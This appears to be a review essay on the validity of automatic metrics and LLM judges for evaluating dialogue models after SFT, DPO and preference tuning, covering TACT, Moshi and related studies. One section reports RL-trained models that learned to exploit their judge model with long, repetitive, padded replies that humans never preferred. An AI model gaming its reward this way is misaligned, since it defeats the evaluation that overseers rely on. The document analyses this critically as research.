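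Scores for the use of background facts moved in opposite directions. UniEval's groundedness fell from 0.87 to 0.63, while Themis's knowledge use rose from 1.52 to 4.22. The fall in groundedness was steepest on Dolly, from 0.87 to 0.41. Chen and colleagues point out that some prompts had no background passage, and that in the others the passage made up most of the prompt. The fall is weak evidence that SFT made the model worse at using facts, and it might only show that the metric suits these prompts badly.

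### Can the metrics tell the qualities apart?

The most important finding is that the metrics' ratings of different qualities were strongly correlated. Across all the examples, GPT-4's ratings of its four skills correlated with one another at between 0.90 and 0.99, and Themis's four ratings at between 0.83 and 0.93. UniEval's naturalness and understandability scores correlated at 0.99, which isn't surprising because UniEval received the same response for both and had no training on understandability.

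One explanation is that the qualities really do improve together. When asked who developed calculus, the untuned 6.9-billion-parameter model repeated the word "float" over and over. A response like that fails on every quality, so a model that learns to answer the question improves on all of them.

Pooling responses from before and after SFT also raises the correlations. Suppose two ratings both average 1.8 before tuning and 7.2 after it, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each case. Even if the ratings were unrelated among responses from the same model, they would correlate at about 0.76 in a pool with equal numbers of responses from before and after tuning. Separate correlations for each fine-tuned model would be more informative.

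The other explanation is that each metric produces something close to a single overall judgement under several names, as crowdworkers also seem to do when they score whole dialogues. A comparison of UniEval and Themis gives this explanation some support. Both metrics score four qualities that correspond to questions human raters answered about Topical-Chat. If the metrics measured these qualities well, their scores for the same quality should correlate more strongly than one metric's scores for different qualities, but they correlated less strongly.

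| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Themis context maintenance and Themis knowledge use | 0.93 |
| Themis context maintenance and UniEval coherence | 0.35 |
| Themis naturalness and UniEval naturalness | 0.49 |
| Themis interestingness and UniEval engagingness | −0.05 |
| Themis knowledge use and UniEval groundedness | −0.02 |

UniEval may explain much of this, so the low correlations don't prove that Themis fails to distinguish the qualities. The ratings for different qualities also weren't completely interchangeable. After SFT, GPT-4 gave the 410-million-parameter model 5.08 for turn-taking but 3.85 for reference resolution.

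Chen and colleagues also examined the written explanations. High Themis ratings for context maintenance came with phrases such as "a valid continuation", and high ratings for interestingness came with "detailed" and "informative". This is mildly reassuring, but a model can repeat the wording of a criterion and still base its rating on something else.

Two simple word counts together explained 51% of the variance in GPT-4's turn-taking ratings and 22% in its intent-recognition ratings. One was the number of different words in a response divided by its length, and the other was the response's overlap with the prompt. Untuned models repeat themselves a great deal, so the turn-taking ratings may partly have measured how well a response avoided repetition.

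Consistency checks can't show whether a model judge distinguishes between the qualities it scores. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.87 for model judges scoring naturalness, coherence and engagingness on Topical-Chat. But a judge that gave the same overall score for all three could be perfectly consistent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers have studied the stability of model judges extensively and their construct validity much less.

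A better test is to damage one quality of a text and check whether the scores for its other qualities stay the same. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,000 texts, including summaries and paraphrases, and 18 kinds of damage, such as misspelling words, reordering sentences and reversing a fact. A spelling mistake, for example, should lower the score for grammar but not the score for factual consistency. The paper found that even GPT-4 confused the qualities. In a similar test by Hu and colleagues, ratings that should have stayed the same fell by an average of 0.79 points for Themis and 0.98 for GPT-4. Some of these drops may be legitimate, because it's hard to damage only one quality.

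*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, in which a valid judge changes its verdict when a small edit changes the quality being judged and otherwise keeps it. For the sourdough baker, changing "try less" to "try sixteen hours" should lower the coherence score and leave the naturalness score roughly unchanged. Rewording the advice without changing its meaning should affect neither score. The Pythia study didn't include such a test, so both explanations of its high correlations remain possible.

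### Engagingness and length

UniEval's engagingness has a more obvious fault. For most qualities UniEval gives the whole response one score between 0 and 1, but for engagingness it scores each sentence and adds the results:

engagingness = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ

where m is the number of sentences. Zhong and colleagues wanted to measure the total volume of interesting facts, which is a reasonable aim. However, the sum has no upper limit, so ten dull sentences that score 0.3 each beat two lively ones that score 0.9 each, by 3.0 to 1.8.

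On Dolly, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's UniEval engagingness score fell from 14.45 to 2.98 after SFT, while its Themis interestingness score rose from 1.66 to 3.49. UniEval adds up the engagingness scores of a response's sentences, each at most 1, so the untuned model's responses must have averaged more than 14 sentences. It seems the untuned model scored high on UniEval because its responses rambled.

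The problem also affects UniEval's overall score, which averages five qualities. Engagingness scores are so much larger than the other four that they correlated with the overall score at 0.995. On Dolly, the overall score fell from 3.40 to 1.17, even though naturalness, coherence and understandability all rose. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that SFT had made the model much worse.

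Preference tuning could produce the opposite mistake, because it often makes responses longer, which would raise the sum even if no sentence became more interesting. Developers who use this score should also report the number of sentences and the average score per sentence. The average alone isn't enough, since one lively sentence would score higher than a long answer with many good sentences and a few plain ones.

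### From SFT to preference tuning

Preference-tuning papers also use learned metrics and model judges to score dialogue, but the responses they compare are harder to tell apart than those in the Pythia study. Chen and colleagues tested SFT, which turned models that could barely hold a conversation into usable chatbots. Preference tuning usually starts with models that are already usable. A metric that can distinguish an answer from an advertisement for essays might not distinguish between two sensible answers. UniEval's coherence score averaged 0.96 for each of the three largest models after SFT, leaving very little room for the score to rise.

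The study also collected no human ratings. Chen and colleagues read five to ten of the highest- and lowest-scoring examples for each metric and found the scores reasonable, apart from a few incoherent responses that scored highly on UniEval. But a metric is most likely to be accurate at the extremes, and most comparisons between two good chatbots involve scores in between.

Evidence on stronger chatbots is less encouraging. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, object that most datasets for testing metrics contain replies from old, weak systems. They had three expert annotators check 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, a 2022 model. The annotators found no fluency problems, so a fluency score would not help compare such dialogues. GPT-4's coherence scores correlated with the annotators' labels at only 0.17 to 0.25, depending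 on the prompt. These correlations are imprecise because most of the dialogues were coherent, but any comparison of good chatbots has the same problem.

A developer could check whether a metric still works at this level by having people rate a sample of responses from the SFT and preference-tuned models. The sample should include responses of similar length, and the metric should agree with the raters about which model is better on each quality.

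## A model as judge: the TACT study of task and small-talk dialogue

A model judge can compare thousands of replies on qualities that word counts can't measure, and developers now often use one to show that preference tuning improved a chatbot. *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (Yoon, Son and colleagues, 2025) is a good test case because it scored the same chatbot before and after DPO. The chatbot's win rate with the judge rose from 23% to 41%, and human raters liked the tuned version too. However, the judge had also labelled the training data, and the human raters made a different comparison.

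### Training an assistant to chat and book trains

People who ask an assistant to book something often drift into small talk and then return to the booking. To train chatbots for such conversations, Yoon and colleagues built a dataset called TACT, mostly by inserting small talk into existing conversations about tasks. Their main experiments use 7,199 dialogues on topics such as hotels, trains and restaurants, of which they kept 680 for testing. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to name the user's intent at each turn, such as finding a hotel or just chatting, and then write a reply.

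For DPO, they collected replies from this SFT model and from GPT-4o-mini, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose between them based on whether the reply made sense in context, was specific to the conversation, and was interesting, and whether any move between task and small talk felt natural. This produced 3,009 pairs. Gemini consistently chose the SFT model's replies on task turns, but its choices were more divided on small talk.

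In one of these pairs, the user asks whether a hotel has free Wi-Fi. Both replies say that it does, but the preferred one also offers to book a room. Many users would welcome the offer, but if a lot of the pairs look like this, DPO may mainly have taught the model to end its replies with an offer or a question.

Yoon and colleagues used Gemini to compare each model's replies with GPT-4o's and give a win, tie or loss on each of the same four criteria. They gave GPT-4o four worked examples in its prompt and also told it to control the length of its replies, because model judges may favour long ones.

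### What changed after DPO

| Measure | SFT | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Turns correctly identified as task or small talk | 98.95% | 98.82% |
| Correct intent, per turn | 96.35% | 96.03% |
| Dialogues with every mode and intent correct | 75.59% | 75.74% |
| Successful switches between modes, per dialogue | 1.300 | 1.322 |
| Successful returns to an earlier mode, per dialogue | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| Win rate against GPT-4o | 23.16% | 40.86% |

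The task scores barely changed. Yoon and colleagues take the 75.74% as a sign of greater consistency, but the increase amounts to one of the 680 test dialogues. Their discussion also attributes the SFT model's switching figures to the DPO model. The pairs taught the model how to phrase replies, and it was already good at identifying intents, so the flat scores aren't a failure. But they do mean that the case for DPO depends on the win rate.

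One example shows the kind of improvement Gemini could have been detecting. A user who needs to reach Cambridge by 16:15 remarks that fields and little villages make a train journey feel like an adventure. The SFT model ignores the remark and suggests a train that leaves at 05:09. The DPO model agrees with the user, returns to the booking and recommends a train that leaves at 13:09 and arrives at 14:54. This reply is better by almost any standard. But Gemini was given the conversation without a timetable, so it couldn't have checked whether either train existed.

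DPO raised the win rates of both a 3-billion-parameter Llama, from 30% to 46%, and Qwen3 8B, from 34% to 43%. Yoon and colleagues also tested a combined system in which the SFT model handled tasks and GPT-4o-mini wrote the small talk, and it won only 24% of the time. The DPO model did better than the two models that had supplied its training replies, so it was doing more than imitating GPT-4o-mini. It seems to have learned what kinds of reply Gemini chooses, which is an improvement only if people would choose them too.

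### How ties change a win rate

A model with a 41% win rate may still have won more comparisons than it lost, because ties count as non-wins. Yoon and colleagues report that the DPO model surpassed GPT-4o on transition naturalness, although it won only 33.7% of comparisons. If so, it lost fewer than 33.7% and tied more than 32.6%.

If w is the share of wins and t the share of ties, the win rate is w + t/2 when each tie counts as half a win, and w/(1 − t) when ties are left out. The table applies both formulas to the overall figure of 40.86%, for three possible shares of ties.

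| Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | 51% | 51% |
| 32% | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| 42% | 17% | 62% | 70% |

Gemini judged 42% of comparisons to be ties, so its win rate for the DPO model is 41%, 62% or 70%, depending on how ties are counted. The human raters, who preferred the DPO model 70% of the time, had no tie option on any criterion. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the gap between Gemini's figure and the human one.

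Forced choice may not explain the whole gap between 41% and 70%. People who see no difference but have to choose may split about evenly, which isn't the same as deleting their ties. In that case the first formula applies, and getting from 41% to 70% would require ties in 58% of comparisons and losses in under 1%. Either the raters leaned towards the DPO model in close cases, or they saw clear differences where Gemini's verdict was a tie.

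Ties can also distort a comparison between two versions of a model. Suppose the first version wins 23% of comparisons, ties 50% and loses 27%, while the second wins 41%, ties 12% and loses 47%. The second version's win rate is 18 points higher, but it loses by a wider margin. That can't have happened in TACT if the DPO model won more often than it lost, but readers need the loss rate as well as the win rate to rule it out.

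### What the human raters compared

The ten raters included both language-technology practitioners and general users. They compared the DPO model with GPT-4o on 77 test dialogues, and the overall winner was whichever model took more of the four criteria. The DPO model won 70.1%, or 54 of the 77. The usual margin of error for such a figure is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 77) ≈ 0.10

so the true rate is plausibly anywhere between 60% and 80%. That is safely above half, even though ten people with some specialists among them are hardly a sample of the public. They were also observers. None of them had a train to catch, and they judged replies to conversations that other people or models had written.

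A bigger problem is that the human study, as reported, doesn't include the SFT model. It's impressive that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on this type of dialogue can beat GPT-4o at it, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. The same raters might have preferred the SFT model to GPT-4o 65% of the time. Yoon and colleagues could have settled this by showing the raters replies from the SFT and DPO models side by side. With 77 dialogues, the DPO model would have needed to win about 62% of them to be clearly ahead.

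### One model as labeller and judge

Yoon and colleagues chose Gemini as the judge for its "independence from all evaluated models". None of the models they tested is a Gemini model, but one was trained with DPO on 3,009 of Gemini's choices. Those choices reflect qualities that people would also value and quirks peculiar to Gemini, and DPO trains the model towards both. When Gemini then judges the result, the quirks raise the score as well as the qualities. The SFT model had no such training, so the comparison is biased against it.

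Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how large this tilt can be. In their main experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote responses to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a small model on each set. Both large models then judged the two copies against each other. For each copy, the researchers calculated the percentage by which the win rate from its teacher, the model that wrote its training responses, exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates. The leakage score is the mean of the two percentages.

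The score was 23.6% when the small model, Mistral 7B, learned from the judge's own writing. If the two copies are equally good, each judge gives its own student a win rate of about 62% and the other student 38%. The score fell to 5.2%, or about 53% against 47%, when the judges only labelled pairs for DPO. Gemini also only labelled pairs in TACT, so its quirks probably explain only a small part of the rise from 23% to 41%.

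I put limited weight on that estimate, however, because Li and colleagues tested general questions rather than dialogue, and leakage was worse on subjective questions than on mathematics. Their score also does not detect preferences the two judges share. If GPT-4o and Gemini both overrate long answers, both students learn to write long answers and neither judge appears biased.

The human ratings show that the DPO model's advantage over GPT-4o isn't just an artefact of Gemini's quirks as a judge, but we can't tell from them how much of the 18-point gain over the SFT model would remain with a different judge.

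### Training and testing on the same metrics

Afzoon, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *PersoDPO*, used no human raters. They wanted a model to use facts about the user in its replies while staying coherent. They collected replies from six models to 1,500 prompts and scored them with four automatic metrics, two for coherence (one of them UniEval's) and two for fit with the user's persona. The researchers added credit for correct length and format, built about 9,000 pairs of replies with clearly different totals, and tuned a small Qwen2 model on them. They then evaluated the tuned model with the same four metrics.

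The TACT study's most direct comparison is with a plain DPO version of the same model. The training pairs for that version only contrasted validly formatted replies with invalidly formatted ones.

| Metric | Plain DPO | PersoDPO |
|---|---|---|
| UniEval coherence | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Utterance entailment (coherence) | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Persona consistency | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Persona distance (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.44 |

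PersoDPO scores higher on three of the four metrics, but training on a metric should raise its score whether or not the replies improve. More surprisingly, the model that learned only about format scored far higher on UniEval coherence than the model trained on the coherence score. Afzoon and colleagues argue that the higher entailment score makes up for this. The disagreement between the two coherence metrics could equally mean that one of them isn't measuring coherence here.

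The results may also contain a mistake, because the reported standard deviation for the 0.98 is 0.49, and scores between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a standard deviation above 0.14. The results include no human ratings, which could have shown which model was more coherent. Even one metric that wasn't used in training would have helped.

In *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*, Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025) did have a person compare replies from before and after DPO. They trained a reward model on human ratings of Japanese conversations for 12 impressions, such as empathy and trust. Its scores correlated with new human ratings at 0.76 to 0.89. They then used the reward model to label preference pairs for DPO and tuned two chat models towards each impression separately.

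The human ratings often confirmed the gains. After one of the models was tuned for empathy, the rater ranked the new reply at least as high as the old one 84% of the time and also found the replies more natural. But tuning for how easy it was to continue the conversation raised the reward model's score from 6.71 to 7.24 out of 10, while the rater ranked the new reply at least as high only 47% of the time. These figures count ties as wins, so the rater preferred the old reply in the other 53%. The reward model also gave high scores to dull replies such as "Yes". A single rater judged 100 examples for each impression, so any one of these results could reflect that person's taste. Still, the results suggest that a reward model can match people's ratings well on existing conversations but become misleading once a chatbot is trained on it.

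### When a model learns to exploit its judge

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) give a much stronger version of that warning in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the next line of everyday written conversations. One version was trained by SFT on the real lines. Others were trained by reinforcement learning, with a second copy of Qwen scoring how closely each generated line matched the meaning of the real line and how much of the real line's information it included.

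The judge's scores rose steadily, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 for a version that reasoned before replying and 1.4 for one that didn't. Two people then compared 100 lines from each model with the real lines, without knowing which was which. The original model had a win rate of 36.5% and the SFT model 47.25%, but the judge-trained models won no comparisons. (Judging by the fractions, ties counted as half a win.)

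The models had learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details of the conversation, ask needless questions, repeat recent lines word for word, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but others appeared.

The researchers had checked their judge, Qwen, beforehand. Ratings from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with human ratings at above 0.5 on both criteria, and Qwen's ratings correlated with Claude's at above 0.5. This guarantees little about Qwen's agreement with humans, because if both correlations were 0.5, the correlation between Qwen's ratings and human ratings could be as low as −0.5. The tricks also worked less well on Claude, so a stronger judge would probably have helped.

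TACT was much less exposed to this problem. In reinforcement learning, a model keeps producing new replies, and if the judge wrongly scores a bad one highly, training makes such replies more common. The DPO model in TACT learned from a fixed set of replies by two ordinary chatbots, and probably few of those replies were so strange. TACT's judge was also far stronger than a 3-billion-parameter model, and the human raters would surely have noticed replies this bad.

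### How closely judges match people

A judge model can also misjudge replies that weren't trained to score well with it. In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score 17 chat models in conversations of up to ten turns with simulated users. In a pilot, five people rated 59 of the turns on the same three qualities as the judge. The kappas below count close ratings as partial agreement.

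| Quality | Kappa, judge and person | Kappa, two people | Judge's leniency (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.71 | 0.79 | +7.8 |
| Fit with the user's persona | 0.53 | 0.67 | +9.0 |
| Human-like interaction | 0.44 | 0.67 | +5.4 |

Agreement between the judge and the human raters was lower than agreement among the raters. The true gap may be wider, because the raters could see the judge's scores as they worked, which probably moved their ratings closer to the judge's.

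The judge's leniency can skew comparisons between models because it varies from model to model. The judge overrated Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.82 points on a five-point scale, which Gong and colleagues attribute to a bias toward Claude's florid style of empathy. This figure is rough because the sample had 59 turns spread over nine models. The judge's leniency on empathy also grew from 0.18 points in early turns to 0.50 in later ones, so the judge may be least reliable in long conversations.

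Gong and colleagues also rescored 46 dialogues with DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that the new judge was stricter but ranked the models in the same order. I doubt that the order held. Changes in empathy scores ranged from a drop of 61 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a rise of 31 for Gemini 3 Flash, while most models' averages in the main results were within about ten points of each other. There were only about four dialogues per model, so much of this could be noise, but such uneven changes are poor evidence that the ranking is stable.

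In other studies, how well a model judge agrees with people depends heavily on the question, and judges tend to do well when it is narrow. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a judge marked whether voice assistants' responses met specific requirements. It agreed with people more (kappa 0.63) than people agreed with each other (0.56). In *ToolTurns* (2026), kappa was 0.68 for whether an assistant had completed its task but 0.53 for the quality of the dialogue.

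Coherence seems harder to judge. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.70 for the naturalness of 360 conversations with coding assistants and 0.51 for their coherence. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a judge's coherence scores correlated with average human ratings at only 0.46 over 60 conversations. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this low correlation, because their alpha of 0.69 would allow a correlation of at least 0.83. But the better of two judges in *MultiTalk* (2026) reached correlations of 0.84 or more on long spoken conversations. That sample pooled five models, and if some were much better than others, the correlation may mostly show that the judge could tell good models from bad ones.

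Developers usually need to tell models apart, and model judges, like human observers, are better at this than at rating single conversations. When people saw a significant difference between two systems, the judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* always ranked the pair correctly for naturalness, and did so 84% of the time for coherence. This is decent, but a developer comparing an SFT model with its DPO version has only one such pair, and could expect the judge to get the direction wrong on coherence about one time in six.

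### Length, self-preference and position

One predictable error in model judges is length bias, a preference for longer replies regardless of their content. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including TACT's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons that experts had also judged. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, far smaller than the effects reported in 2023.

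However, Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions and caution against assuming that the problem is solved. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of the five judges tested still favoured longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. All five usually preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one, so part of what looks like length bias may be a reasonable preference for completeness. In TACT, the instruction to GPT-4o about length made the comparison with it fairer but did not equalize the length of the SFT and DPO models' replies.

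*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own text because that text is better (*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, 2026). It also isn't universal. The judges in *Judging the Judges* didn't consistently favour their own families, and in the rescoring by Gong and colleagues, DeepSeek gave its own replies lower marks for empathy than Gemini had. Gemini wrote none of the replies in TACT, so the concern there is leakage through the training labels.

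Position bias is a tendency to prefer a reply because it appears first or last. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, the closest of the 21 judges, so position bias is unlikely to have affected the TACT results much. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19. Qwen was also the most consistent judge when it repeated the same comparison, so consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

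Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the MT-Bench experts 83% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.45. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but that would only lower kappa to 0.74. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the 83% excludes every comparison that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If so, even a judge with almost no position bias often disagrees with people about whether two replies are equally good.

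The standard remedy for position bias creates more ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdict changes. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the median judge changed its verdict on about 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from a harder benchmark. Suppose two models each win 50 of 100 comparisons in one order, and reversing the order changes 20 verdicts, ten from each model's wins. Each model now has 40 wins and 20 ties. If ties count as non-wins, both win rates fall from 50% to 40%, although the judge and the replies are the same.

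## Rating live spoken conversations: the Moshi study

*Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to compare Moshi, a voice chatbot from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, before and after preference tuning. The TACT study had no such comparison for its chatbot. People talked to both versions of Moshi, and raters then scored transcripts of the conversations. The tuned version scored higher for engagement in conversations of about 30, 90 and 120 seconds, but it scored higher on both coherence and relevance only at 30 seconds. Tuning also made Moshi much more talkative, which may explain part of the engagement result.

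### A chatbot that listens while it speaks

Many voice assistants wait for the user to stop, turn the speech into text, write a reply and read it out. Moshi is "full-duplex", meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Every 0.08 seconds, it takes in a slice of the user's audio and produces a slice of its own, which may be silence, along with one text token. The text token is either part of a word Moshi is saying or a padding token, which fills the time when no new word is due.

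Moshi's timing therefore depends on when it outputs words and when it outputs padding, so preference tuning can change when it talks as well as what it says. Timing matters because even a good answer can spoil a spoken conversation if it comes too early or too late.

### Preference pairs from users' conversations

Wu and colleagues let many users talk to Moshi about whatever they liked. They transcribed the conversations with a timestamp for each word and deleted the users' audio for privacy. Mistral Large 2, a text model, then scored Moshi's turns for helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy, following instructions and tone, and for whether Moshi interrupted the user or failed to answer.

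When the content of Moshi's reply was bad, Mistral wrote a better one, and the two became a preference pair. Language models can't always judge timing from a transcript, so the researchers also used a program to detect interruptions and long silences. If Moshi had interrupted with a reasonable reply, the preferred version was the same reply, delayed until the user had finished. If Moshi had stayed silent, Mistral wrote an answer for it to give on time. A speech synthesiser then produced the new replies in Moshi's voice and recreated the users' side of the conversation with its original timing.

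Mistral supplied most of the preferences for the users' conversations, and no user chose between two replies. The process produced 154,301 pairs without overlapping contexts. Silence was by far the most common fault. The researchers trained separate versions of Moshi to test the effect of each kind of pair.

| Training pairs | Number | Question answering (%) | Safety (%) | Replay length (words) |
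|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Moshi) | – | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content faults only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Silences only | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| All pairs | 154,301 | 39.8 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

The question-answering score is average accuracy on three sets of spoken factual questions. The safety score is average accuracy on two tests of whether Moshi refuses unsafe requests. One of the tests also checks whether it answers safe ones. Replay length is the number of words Moshi produces before reaching 20 padding tokens, so it rises when Moshi talks longer or leaves fewer gaps.

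The silence pairs alone produced most of the gains, but they also led to a speech rate that Wu and colleagues call "runaway". For the final mix, they cut the silence pairs to about 9,000 and kept about 16,000 interruption pairs. The other 73% of the mix involved content faults, sometimes combined with timing faults. The final model was less talkative than the one trained on all the pairs, but its replay length was still about two and a half times the original model's.

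### Length-normalised DPO

In plain DPO, the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so longer replies can carry more weight. If training makes every token 5% more likely, a 10-token reply becomes 1.6 times as likely and a 40-token reply becomes 7 times as likely, even though the change per token is the same. Length-normalised DPO divides each sum by the number of tokens:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − (β/|y⁻|) log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

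Here |y⁺| and |y⁻| are the lengths of the preferred and rejected replies, and the other symbols are defined as before. In the example, both replies now contribute β × log 1.05, or about 0.049β.

Wu and colleagues calculated these probabilities from Moshi's text tokens alone. When they included the audio tokens in the same loss, question answering fell to 35.5% and safety to 69.7%, slightly worse than before tuning.

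Length normalisation doesn't necessarily keep replies short. On the same 93,490 pairs, plain DPO gave a replay length of 24.1 words, while the normalised version gave 51.4. One possible reason is that dividing by length shrinks the margin between the two replies, much as a smaller β would, letting the model move further from its starting point. Raising β from 0.3 to 2 restrained the normalised model, cutting its replay length to 34.5 words.

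Plain DPO also left question answering at 36.2%, almost where it started. Among the versions trained from this Moshi model for which the paper gives both replay length and question-answering score, those with a replay length under 27 words scored at most 37.2% on questions, and those above 34 words scored at least 38.2%. The original Moshi may have lost marks by saying too little, so part of the gain may have come from answering more often rather than from knowing more. The version with β at 2 scored 38.2% on questions and 79.3% on safety, which suggests that Moshi didn't need to talk so much to improve.

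### Talking first, rating later

Wu and colleagues split the human evaluation into two stages because people struggle to recall the details of a conversation. In the first stage, fluent English speakers from several countries talked with each version of Moshi for between 30 seconds and a little over two minutes. They were given broad topics, such as asking for a film recommendation, but chose their own words. Some topics were unsafe, and speakers could press Moshi if it refused to help. This produced four hours of conversation with each version.

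In the second stage, annotators read the transcripts, which included timestamps, and scored each conversation from 0 to 4 on three qualities:

- Coherence and flow covered whether replies made sense across turns and whether the exchange ran smoothly.
- Engagement covered whether replies felt lively or encouraged the user to continue.
- Relevance and helpfulness covered whether replies addressed what the user wanted, with credit for properly refusing an unsafe request.

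The people who took part in the conversations therefore never rated them, and observers can disagree with each other or misjudge what participants liked. The three observers in the study by Numaya and colleagues agreed little on engagement, with an alpha of only 0.13. Wu and colleagues report no agreement figure for their annotators and suggest collecting users' own ratings in future. The annotators also marked individual turns that were unsafe, false or contrary to instructions, but the paper doesn't report the results.

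To correct for strict and lenient raters, the researchers standardised the scores:

z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Standardizing each rater's scores turns a 3 into +1 if the rater averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and into 0 if the rater averages 3. This makes raters easier to compare, but it also removes the absolute level of their ratings, so one version can score higher than the other even when both are poor.

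Wu and colleagues excluded some conversations, such as those on topics that only one version had discussed, and then randomly selected 99 from each version. They repeated the selection three times and combined the results. The paper plots the average scores, but its text gives only the direction of the differences and no significance test.

The sample size gives a rough idea of how large a difference would need to be. If the 99 conversations were spread evenly over the three durations, each comparison would have 33 per version. With a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for the difference would be

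1.96 × √(1/33 + 1/33) ≈ 0.48

so a gap of less than about half a standard deviation at any one duration could easily be chance. Repeating the selection helps only to the extent that it brings in conversations the first one left out. The consistent direction of the engagement result across all three durations is somewhat reassuring, but the trade-offs in longer conversations could be partly noise.

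### Was Moshi more engaging or just more talkative?

In conversations of about 90 and 120 seconds, the tuned version still led on engagement, but with trade-offs in coherence and relevance. Wu and colleagues point out that their preference pairs mostly corrected the first bad reply in a conversation, so the training improved the opening more than later replies. The ratings would also fit another explanation, that a talkative chatbot has more chances to interrupt or lose track of the topic as a conversation goes on.

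The engagement scale favoured talkativeness. The lowest score was for "very brief or single-word answers", and the highest was for a proactive chatbot that asked questions and showed empathy or enthusiasm. The training had a similar aim, since Mistral scored the tone of Moshi's replies on whether they were "lively and engaging", which is very close to what the annotators later judged. Using human annotators made this less circular than testing a model on its training metric, but the engagement score was still likely to reward the behaviour that the training pairs had taught.

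One published transcript of the tuned version shows how a conversation can be more engaging than coherent. A user is nervous about a first trip abroad, to Australia. Moshi sounds supportive, asks several questions and speaks 106 of the 140 words in the first 49 seconds. But when the user mentions never having travelled internationally, it replies "That's great." Later, about half a second after the user starts to say that they know nothing about the country, Moshi begins reassuring them and talks over them for a second and a half. An annotator could reasonably score this conversation high for engagement and lower for flow.

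Talkativeness probably isn't the whole explanation. The original Moshi often failed to answer, and users have good reason to find a chatbot unengaging when they have to prompt it again, so some of the extra talk was a real improvement. At 30 seconds, the tuned version also scored higher on coherence and relevance. Talking more wouldn't guarantee that, although a good general impression could have raised those scores along with engagement.

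The version that people spoke to may also have been less talkative than its replay length of 51.4 suggests. Wu and colleagues ran it with a "padding multiplier" of 2, which presumably makes padding tokens more likely and so gives the user more room to speak. They used a multiplier of 2.6 for a tuned model with another voice and a replay length of 91.3. They don't report how much either version spoke in the rated conversations.

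Researchers could largely settle this by counting Moshi's words per minute in each transcript and checking whether the tuned version still scores higher in conversations where the two versions spoke about equally. They could also have people rate the version with β at 2, which kept most of the gain in question answering but talked much less.

### What transcripts leave out

Timestamps let a careful reader detect pauses and interruptions, but a transcript loses tone of voice, emotion and sound quality. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) suggests how much these matter. Its listeners compared recordings of the same words in the same voice, which would have had identical transcripts, and chose the sad delivery over the neutral one only about 22% of the time.

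During development, Wu and colleagues found that some versions of Moshi made noises during silences that the automatic measures missed, so they also talked to the models themselves. To check pronunciation, they compared Moshi's text with a speech recogniser's transcript of its audio. The speech remained intelligible after tuning, with the word error rate falling slightly from 5.7% to 4.9%, but the error rate doesn't measure whether Moshi sounded warm or bored.

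Model judges that listen to the audio could help, but they are less reliable on sound than on content. *WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models agreed with people more closely and consistently about what a voice chatbot said than about how it sounded. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, the model judges on average slightly preferred happy speech to neutral, while listeners chose the happy version only 41% of the time.

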